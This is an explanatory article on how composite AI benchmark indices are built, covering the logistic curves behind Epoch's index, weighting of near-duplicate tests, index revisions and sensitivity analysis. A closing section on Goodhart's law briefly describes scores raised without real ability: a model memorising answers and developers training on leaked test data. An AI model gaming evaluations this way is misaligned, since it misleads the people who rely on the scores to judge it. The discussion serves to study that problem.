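| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 122.0 | 82% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o4-mini (high) | 143.5 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 share none of these tests, but other models link their results. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini have scores on both GSM8K and the competition problems, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have scores on both the competition problems and FrontierMath.

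Some of these links are weak. Every model in Epoch's table with a score on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME got at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second, so they all sit near the flat ends of both curves. Other benchmarks in the index can help bridge the gap, but the same problem arises with any new and very hard test. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

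The scores alone also don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. So someone has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

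Claude scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 points on the index. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude's on the paper's scale but only 15% higher on the index. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each scale's zero point is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

### How the curve sets the size of a gap

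Suppose one model scores 88% on a test of slope 1 and another scores 27%. Turning the logistic function around gives each model's distance from the test's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

This is 1.99 for the first model and −0.99 for the second, a gap of about 3 units. If the slope were 2, the same scores would give a gap of about 1.5 units.

The estimated gap between the two models also depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues tried a "clipped" straight line, on which scores rise evenly with capability from 0% to 100% and are flat outside that range. If this line is as steep as the logistic curve is at 50%, the gap is 2.44 units instead of 3.

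The relative sizes of gaps also change with the curve. In the table below, the improvement from 27% to 50% counts as one step on every curve. The normal curve is the S-shape that comes from the bell curve, and the complementary log-log curve is a lopsided S-shape.

| Curve | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
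| Clipped line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The models rank in the same order under all four curves, since a higher score always means more capability. But under the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% is nearly twice as big an improvement as going from 27% to 50%, while under the clipped line it is less than half as big.

In principle, the data could show which curve is right. Chess ratings once used the normal curve, and the logistic replaced it because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Epoch has far less evidence for choosing between curves. When Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with the clipped line, the two fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, respectively.

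The choice of curve matters most for the links between generations of models. If GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME both had a slope of 1, GPT-4o mini's scores of 91% and 7% would put the tests' difficulties 4.9 units apart under the logistic curve but only 3.4 under the matching straight line. A long chain of these links could stretch or shrink the distance between old and new models a lot, although models with middling scores on both tests would limit this distortion.

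### One ability or several?

The formula represents each model's capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. The simplification is better when results on different tests are more closely correlated.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* found that, across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields, such as maths and coding. A single capability estimate also predicts scores well. Ho and colleagues found that its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

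*Messier* (2026) provides a partly independent check on Epoch's ranking. It applies the Rasch model to AI agents' results on individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks. For the 74 models on both lists, its ranking is close to Epoch's.

Principal component analysis is another way to look for separate abilities. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture most of the variation.

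Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis of the index's data. The first component, which looks like general capability, accounted for about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

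The second component was much smaller. Epoch gives no percentage for it, but found it only borderline significant when compared with the components of random data of the same shape. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld. Tests of video, visual physics and advanced maths had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was among the lowest. The remaining components were no larger than noise would produce.

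The data may be less simple than these results suggest, because Epoch filled in many missing scores using the results of similar models. But *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a more recent set of scores. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and a comparison with random data again supported only one factor. According to the paper's full title, however, structural and predictive tests disagree about economic benchmarks, so a dominant component isn't enough to establish whether a benchmark is valid.

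Older studies disagree about how many factors underlie test scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one the same year. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities, which factor analysis then can't detect.

### Where a single ability fails

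Models with almost the same index score can perform very differently on a particular test. In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (index score 113.6) scored 84% on GSM8K, while Falcon-180B (114.0) scored 54%. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

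*AI Cartography* (2026) argues that if results depend on two or more abilities, two models can have the same total but different profiles, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A buyer who needs a model for photographs could therefore choose badly by looking only at the total. Epoch partly deals with this by publishing separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A maths score of 160 means a model does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

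A single ability scale fails most clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ordering of abilities and difficulties can account for both patterns.

In 2026 researchers therefore built a Bayesian version with four abilities instead of one. Each test draws on the four to different degrees, and a model can offset weakness in one with strength in another. They named the abilities after the tests that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering. The best models were ahead of every human group on science but behind human experts on the puzzles. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much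 better than a one-ability version.

However, the four abilities depend on the researchers' assumptions as well as the scores. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and at first the program produced different abilities each time it ran. The researchers had to add two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups and older models differently. No leading model had scores on the tests that best define legacy question answering, so humans may lead there only because the models tested were older. The results are strong evidence that a single ability can't describe both people and models, but weaker evidence that describing models takes exactly four.

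Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the large first component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. The test scores would look much the same either way. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

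Comparing models released years apart has a similar effect. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 on nearly every test, which makes the tests look closely related even if they measure separate abilities. Epoch acknowledges that including models from a wide range of dates raises the correlations it finds between tests. A single number is therefore probably more useful for comparing generations of models than for choosing between this month's leaders, which differ less in overall strength and more in what they are good at.

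### Are the steps equal?

Even if one ability is a good enough summary, ten points on the index may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says the scale is linear and that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this, though he accepts that the order is broadly sound. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, even if the test is short and somewhat narrow. But nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. That would require the score to track almost exactly how many questions a pupil can answer, and that number to track mathematical ability almost exactly. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, or that one release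 was a bigger leap than another, need the same precision.

He then argues that the curve determines the gaps between scores. IQ scores work similarly, since test designers fit people's ranks to a bell curve and read the distances from it. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers defined it that way.

Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would make little difference to the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with models' plain rank, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of index scores. This is reassuring about the order and the general upward trend, but it doesn't show that the gaps between scores are right, because ranks contain no information about gaps. For example, the top rank rises by one place if a company releases one large upgrade, but by a hundred if it reaches the same ability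 through a hundred small releases.

Lewis's more serious objection is that Epoch uses a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, changing only its position and steepness. On any given test, whether of chess, science or software, a rise from 22% to 37% must then represent about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 94%. (Both gains are a little over 0.7 units on a logistic curve with a slope of 1.) He sees no reason why such different tests should share one shape. If each test could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that kept that order would fit equally well.

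Benchmark makers aim for a difficulty that separates current models, because a test that every model passes or fails is no use to them. Suppose progress slows, so that each new model gains 1 unit of ability instead of 2, while makers produce tests with a slope of 2 instead of 1. A model 1 unit above the new test then scores 88%, the same as a model 2 units above the old one. Only scores from models that have taken both tests can show that progress has slowed. Those models often score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, where the result depends most on the assumed curve.

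Lewis found signs that the tests have changed. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values. Many of the newer tests also concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suits reasoning models. He suggests this might explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests may be more precise, in which case the formula corrects for the difference. Older tests may also appear to have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data score close to full marks on them.

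If test makers built tests with identical slopes, so that the Rasch model fitted perfectly, equal steps on the scale would mean equal changes in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but not necessarily equal changes in the ability to do science or write software.

### What survives the objection

The disagreement here is smaller than the essay's title suggests. Epoch says that other things people care about need not change linearly with index points, and calls its work "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. One commenter on the essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another compared AI with temperature, where different kinds of thermometer are calibrated to match at certain points but disagree between them. Scientists still made temperature useful by checking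 which measurements predicted the outcomes they cared about.

Epoch's claim of linearity does hold in a narrow sense. The formula implies that

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

so a ten-point rise multiplies a model's predicted odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The factor differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ. This is a statement about test results that anyone can check against new scores, but "impressive" suggests something broader, and the formula offers no support for that.

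One possible remedy is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to an outside quantity, but that the resulting number is harder to interpret. The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch's index launched, five points on it corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

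Even with a scale in hours, it is unclear how large an improvement is. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If hours measured capability directly, that upgrade would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view about what capability is.

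The order of models is reliable when the gaps between their scores are large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, and it seems unlikely that any plausible curve would reverse them. Small gaps are less reliable. In an early edition of the index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its medium setting and 149.6 at its high setting, although the high setting did better on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath.

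A buyer can also use a model's index score to estimate how the model would do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, at least where the index has plenty of data, then check the estimate when the result arrives. These predictions don't require equal steps on the index scale, because changing the curves that relate index scores to benchmark scores can offset any stretching of the scale.

Comparisons between gaps in different parts of the scale are the hardest to defend. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. They suggest that GPT-5 seemed a smaller advance because so many other models came out in between, or that the estimates for early models are poor because the data are sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps mostly reflect the assumed curve. We can't tell from the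 scores which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence that the later jump was larger. The evidence would be stronger if the later jump also came out larger under several other curves, including ones that vary between benchmarks.

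## How the choice and repetition of tests moves the ranking

The maker of a composite score decides which tests go into it, how to run them and when to replace them. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first, even when the models stay the same.

The simplest case is an index that lists the same test twice. Suppose the index averages three tests with equal weights:

| | Coding | Science | Writing | Average | Average with coding listed twice |
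|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 68.75 |
| Model B | 60 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 64.5 |

B leads by one point when each test is listed once, but A leads by more than four when coding is listed twice. The second listing raises coding's share of the total from a third to a half. A test that appears k times alongside m other tests has a share of k/(k + m), so five copies among nine other tests would make up 36% of the index.

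Tests that largely repeat each other are common. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 23 tasks. A single principal component accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. That partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5.4 to small open models that would do worse on almost any test. Still, anyone who averaged all 23 tasks would have far fewer than 23 independent pieces of evidence.

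### Sharing weight between similar tests

Deleting near-copies would throw away information, since a second test of the same ability reduces noise and may separate models that the first one can't. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose keeping every test and making similar ones share their weight. Earlier methods could ignore exact copies, but gave no guarantee once a copy differed slightly from the original. The new approach starts from a distance between every pair of tests and asks four things of the weights:

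- Every test gets some weight.
- Tests in equivalent positions get equal weight, and near-copies get nearly equal weight.
- A small change to a test changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy barely affects the weights of tests that are unlike it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stronger requirement, that a test and its near-copies together keep the weight the original had alone, leads to a contradiction. With one science test and three very similar coding tests, the coding tests together should get half the weight. If two of them are almost identical and the third differs a little more, those two should share half of the coding weight and the third should get the rest, so the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. If all three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. As the three tests become more alike, the two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, but their weights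 stay different. The researchers therefore settled for the weaker requirement that a near-copy should affect only the weights of tests similar to it.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a practical way to calculate such weights. Their main example is a campaign that floods a news feed with variations of one post, but the method works for anything with a distance:

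1. Pick a radius and link every pair of tests that are no further apart than that.
2. Group linked tests that have the same neighbours.
3. Give each group an equal share of the weight and divide it equally within the group.
4. Repeat for every radius from zero up to a chosen limit, and average the results.

Suppose two coding tests are 0.1 apart, a science test is 1 away from both, and the radius is limited to 0.5. For radii below 0.1, no tests are linked and each gets a third of the weight. For radii from 0.1 to 0.5, the coding tests form one group, so the science test gets half the weight and each coding test gets a quarter. The smaller radii make up a fifth of the range, so the science test's average weight is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 47%, compared with 33% under equal weights. If the coding tests were only 0.01 apart, the science test's weight would be almost 50%.

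Under equal weights, adding enough copies of a test can push its share of the total weight towards 100%. Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the gain from copying that doesn't depend on the number of copies, but the limit is loose. For an index of ten tests, if the method gives every radius equal importance, the limit is 20 percentage points even when the copies differ from the original by only a thousandth of the maximum radius. The limit covers the worst case, and the method does much better than that in the example above.

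Both papers leave the user to decide how to measure the distance between benchmarks, which is the harder problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 25% of the Intelligence Index, both give the model a command line and run tests on the result, so they are close if distance depends on format but further apart if it depends on subject.

Tests with similar descriptions can rank models differently. Berriche and colleagues compared the model rankings within two pairs of similar cybersecurity tasks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The pairs scored only 0.29 and 0.24, largely because the benchmarks differed in whether they gave partial credit and whether they accepted another name for the right answer. Clone-robust weighting would make these tasks share weight if it measured similarity by their descriptions,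 but would treat them as nearly independent if it used their results. The method therefore shifts the dispute from weights to how to measure similarity. That is some progress, because the maker of a composite score can choose a measure of similarity before seeing who benefits.

### A trial on published scores

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested the idea on scores that developers had published with their models. They collected 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10.3% of the table. To compare models that had taken different tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, much as Epoch AI does. Their weights come from how crowded the area around each benchmark is:

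crowding of test i = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

weight of test i ∝ 1 / crowding of test i

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between tests i and j, and h sets how close two tests must be to count as neighbours. A language model turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two tests is the angle between their lists. The sum includes the test itself, so a test with no neighbours has a crowding of 1 and keeps its full weight. If two identical tests have no other neighbours, each has a crowding of 2 and gets half the weight. The weight falls gradually as tests get closer, so a pair separated by a distance of h, again with no other neighbours, has about 1.25 times the weight of one isolated test.

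Lin and Lin then took eight benchmarks as originals, added four copies, and measured how far models moved in the ranking. With complete copies, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under crowding weights. Crowding weights thus removed about two-thirds of the effect, though a shift of two places among 354 configurations was already modest. A few copies have little influence in a pool of 148 benchmarks, but they would change the ranking far more in an index of nine.

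In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the full pool of tests with a suite of ten benchmarks from an older version of the Intelligence Index. They kept the models the same, held back whole families of related benchmarks, and checked how well each ranking matched the order of models on the held-back tests. Among models with at least three scores in the small suite, the average rank correlation was 0.804 with the small suite and 0.839 with the full pool. Among models with at least one, it was 0.765 with the small suite and 0.802 with the full pool.

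The improvement came from the extra tests, with no measurable contribution from the weights. Equal weights on the full pool predicted the held-back tests about as well, with correlations of 0.840 and 0.799. A simpler statistical method without crowding weights had slightly higher correlations than either, at 0.849 and 0.815. Lin and Lin stopped their fitting procedure after six rounds, and the full pool's predictions got worse when they ran it for 48. The reason to use crowding weights is therefore that they protect against copies, and a maker who controls the list of tests needs that protection less than one who accepts whatever developers publish.

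Crowding weights can fail on published scores because developers choose which tests to report. Suppose a coding test appears in five near-identical versions and a science test in one. Crowding weights give each coding version 0.2 and science 1. For a model with all six scores, coding and science count equally, as intended. For a model with the science score but only one coding score, coding gets only a sixth of the total weight, whereas equal weights would give each subject half. Lin and Lin found that such gaps can reverse the benefit of crowding weights, making rankings less stable than under equal weights.

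The proposed remedy is to calculate the crowding separately for each model, counting only the tests it reported, so that a model's only coding score gets full weight. In experiments with copied benchmarks, this removed the reversal and kept predictions close to those of equal weighting. But it can't recover a bad result that the developer never published.

### Why different tests make a ranking less stable

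Even when near-identical tests share a single weight, the remaining tests may disagree. Zhang and Hardt found in 2024 that the more the tests disagree, the less stable the ranking is. The maker of a composite score can get a very stable ranking by choosing tests that all measure the same thing, so stability alone is a poor sign of quality.

Later work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer points out that tests, unlike voters in an election, need not count equally, so two near-identical tests can fairly share one vote. When tests rank models differently, this keeps the number of near-copies on each side from deciding the order. It doesn't settle how to rank a model that is better at coding but worse at science than another, since that depends on how much each subject should count. Lin and Lin's results suggest that the maker of a composite score should accept some of that instability, because their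 broader pool of tests was better at predicting results on new tests.

### One test, several possible scores

A model's score on a benchmark also depends on the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length and the program that finds the answer in the model's output. Berriche and colleagues found 15 recurring faults of this kind in the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 48,662 questions.

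The worst cases are plain errors. RedSage-Bench stopped each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the benchmark cut it off before it answered. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. If the benchmark made up 10% of an index, the error would have lowered Qwen3.6's composite score by more than eight points.

Other differences come from choices that evaluators could defend. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can let the model write its answer or check which option it assigns the highest probability. Switching between these methods moved one model's score by 40.9 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was only 2.8 points. The maker of a composite score who checks a new scoring method on a few typical models could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

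The researchers then reran every model with the same settings wherever a benchmark's content allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight benchmarks on which it could move, so this doesn't mean that three-place shifts are typical. But among ten models, three places can separate one that a security team would shortlist from one it would ignore. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their settings are correct, and a composite built on them would also depend on their choices.

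### What a new version changes

Makers of composite scores must also replace tests as models improve. Between version 4.1 of its index in June 2026 and version 5 in October, Artificial Analysis dropped five of the nine tests and replaced the other four with new versions.

The published category weights understate the change. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave 30% to Agents, 20% to Coding, 30% to General and 20% to Scientific Reasoning, and version 5 made the shares equal. But the company also moved tests between categories. GDP.pdf went from General to Knowledge Work, the new name for Agents. HLE-Diamond went into General, although the exam it replaced had counted as Scientific Reasoning. Sorting the older tests by version 5's categories shows what happened to the weights:

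| Category in version 5 | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | 34% | 40% | 25% |
| Coding | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Science | 12% | 10% | 25% |
| General | 30% | 30% | 25% |

By this count, the weight on science more than doubled between September and October, so a model strong in science could have risen in the ranking without improving.

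Revisions to the Intelligence Index can change the gap between two models, as they did for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis said the two models performed similarly on the index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On 4 September, version 4.2 put Astra four points ahead. Within days, version 4.3 widened the lead to six points, 53 to 47.

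The component results in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explain much of Astra's lead over Sol. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was new in version 4.3 and had a weight of 10%, so that test contributed 1.9 points to the lead. Astra's hallucination rate was 51% against Sol's 92%, which added another two points. Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks. GDPval-AA had been the most important test in June, with a weight of 20%, but its weight was down to 10% by September, and version 5 dropped it.

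The same revisions lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 63 in August to 51 in September. Smaller revisions also affect results. Astra's result on GDP.pdf fell from 33.2% to 31% between versions 4.2 and 4.3, when Artificial Analysis changed how it prepared page images.

Artificial Analysis gave good reasons for the revisions, including saturated tests and the need for more private questions. It also said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through earlier model launches. Nothing suggests that it chose tests to favour OpenAI. But a maker that revises its index just after a major launch can see which models will gain. Makers could better protect readers by announcing the rules for replacing tests in advance and publishing scores under both the old and new versions for a while.

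### How staff altered the Doing Business ranking

People who care about a ranking may try to improve their place in it. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, for example, scored about 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments advertised their positions and designed reforms to raise them.

In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after finding irregularities in the data. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm's findings appeared in September 2021. According to the investigators, a draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. The Bank was seeking a capital increase at the time, and senior managers pressed the team to find a better result. Staff considered changing the method, such as by including data from Hong Kong. In the end they changed some of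 China's underlying data, and the published edition ranked China 78th. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her own role. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

*Doing Business* published its method, but this didn't prevent changes to its data, because readers could check only the arithmetic and not the figures that went into it. AI indices have a similar problem with private tests, which supplied about 20% of the Intelligence Index's weight in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5. Keeping questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An independent auditor could check the questions and raw answers if given access to them.

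### Testing how firm a ranking is

Honest makers still have to choose between defensible options, and they can show how much those choices affect the ranking. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two checks. *Uncertainty analysis* recalculates the composite many times under different reasonable choices and records how the ranks vary. *Sensitivity analysis* then identifies which choice caused most of the variation. The choices can include the list of tests, the scaling, the weights, the averaging rule and the treatment of missing scores.

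Models A and B from the start of this section make a small example. Suppose the maker is unsure whether to list coding once or twice, and whether to use an arithmetic or a geometric mean. That gives four versions of A's lead over B:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coding listed once | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Coding listed twice | +4.3 | +3.5 |

The uncertainty analysis finds that A wins in two versions and B in two, so the ranking isn't firm. For the sensitivity analysis, the share of the variance that comes from one choice is

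V(average lead for each option) / V(lead)

where V is the variance. Averaging each row gives leads of about −1.4 and +3.9, which are far apart. Averaging each column gives +1.6 and +0.9, which are close. The choice of list accounts for about 98% of the variance and the choice of mean for about 2%. A maker with limited time should therefore settle whether the second coding test adds anything new, and not worry about the type of average.

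A real analysis has too many combinations to list, so a computer draws thousands of them at random. Few AI benchmarks do this, but some report simpler checks. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score AI agents on psychology experiments, with weights of 15% for finishing, 35% for accuracy and 50% for behaving as people do. They call these weights a design choice and recalculate the results with three alternative sets.

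Weights can take any value, so it is more informative to ask what share of all possible weights would put A ahead. With coding listed once, A is 20 points ahead in coding, 8 behind in science and 15 behind in writing. A therefore wins whenever

20w₁ − 8w₂ − 15w₃ > 0

where the three weights are positive and add up to 1. All such sets of weights form a triangle, with each corner giving one test all the weight. A wins in the corner that belongs to coding. Moving from there towards science, A keeps its lead for 20/28 of the way. Moving towards writing, it keeps it for 20/35 of the way. The area of that corner as a share of the whole triangle is

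20/28 × 20/35 = 0.41

A wins under 41% of possible weights and B under 59%. Equal weights put B ahead, but a reader who cares more about coding could reasonably prefer A.

Some of those weights are extreme, such as 98% for writing. If every test must have at least 20% of the weight, A's share falls to 35%, so the maker should state the permitted range along with the result. Near-copies of a test also distort this measure. If coding appears twice and the computer draws weights for four tests instead of three, A's share rises from 41% to 70%, although the evidence is the same. The maker needs to group similar tests before drawing the weights.

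Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing weights. One model *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. It then ranks higher under any set of positive weights, and listing tests twice can't change that. If A had scored 71 in both science and writing, no set of positive weights would have put B ahead.

One model rarely dominates a close rival. If two models were equally likely to win each of ten independent components, one of them would win all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average. Real tests are correlated, so dominance is more common than that, particularly between models of different generations. In version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Fable was ahead on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, so neither dominated. Moving a few points of weight from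 one pair of tests to the other would have broken the tie.

Whether one model dominates another also depends on which tests are included. Astra's weaker result on GDPval-AA was enough to stop it from dominating Sol in September. Version 5 of the index dropped that test, so the result no longer counts against Astra, but a buyer with similar office work to do would still want to know about it.

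## How developers and models raise a score without earning it

When an index maker publishes its weights, readers can argue about the score, but developers can also see which improvements would raise it most. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer can reward only what it can measure, so a worker with several tasks shifts effort to the measured ones. Teachers whose pay depends on test results, for example, may drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

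### Where the effort goes

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of hours, and each hour of work on test i raises the result by gᵢ points. With hᵢ hours on each test, the composite rises by

w₁g₁h₁ + w₂g₂h₂ + … + wₙgₙhₙ

A developer raises the composite most by spending the next hour on the test with the highest wᵢgᵢ, the test's weight times the gain in its score from an hour of work. If the gains stay constant, spending every hour on that test maximizes the composite.

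If a composite gives two tests equal weight, and an hour of work adds 4 points to the first test but 1 to the second, ten hours on the first add 40 points to its score and 20 to the composite. The same time on the second adds only 5 to the composite. A developer trying to maximize the composite would have no reason to work on the second test unless it had more than 80% of the weight.

In practice, gains shrink as the easy improvements run out. If the gain on the first test starts at 4 points an hour and falls by half a point every hour, it reaches 1 point an hour after six hours, and the developer spends the other four hours on the second test. In either case, the developer spends no time on an ability that no test measures, because its weight is zero, however much users need it.

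Developers also care about their customers and reputations, so they don't neglect unscored abilities entirely. But the more money and publicity depend on a score, the more they favor the abilities it measures. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when important parts of a job are hard to measure, an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, because a large bonus for the measurable parts would draw effort away from the rest.

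Spending more hours on heavily weighted abilities isn't gaming as long as the hours improve those abilities. A developer who works on coding because it carries a lot of weight still ends up with a model that writes better code. Developers have an incentive to game the score when they can raise it faster without improving the ability. If an hour of honest work adds 1 point and an hour of training on leaked answers adds 10, a developer gains more per hour by training on the leaked answers.

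The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- *Regressional*: a score is part ability and part luck, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck.
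- *Extremal*: a score that tracks ability over the usual range may stop doing so at the top. A coding test can work well until the best models have solved every sound task and only faulty ones remain.
- *Causal*: ability raises the score, but raising the score doesn't raise ability. A model that memorises the answers gets better marks without getting better at the work.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own learn which measure counts and work on that, as a company does when it enters a specially tuned version of its model in a ranking.

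### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. In each task, the model must fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests check the fix. The problems and the original human fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that were not in the description, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, they checked for additional features missing from the description. For example, one task described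 a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

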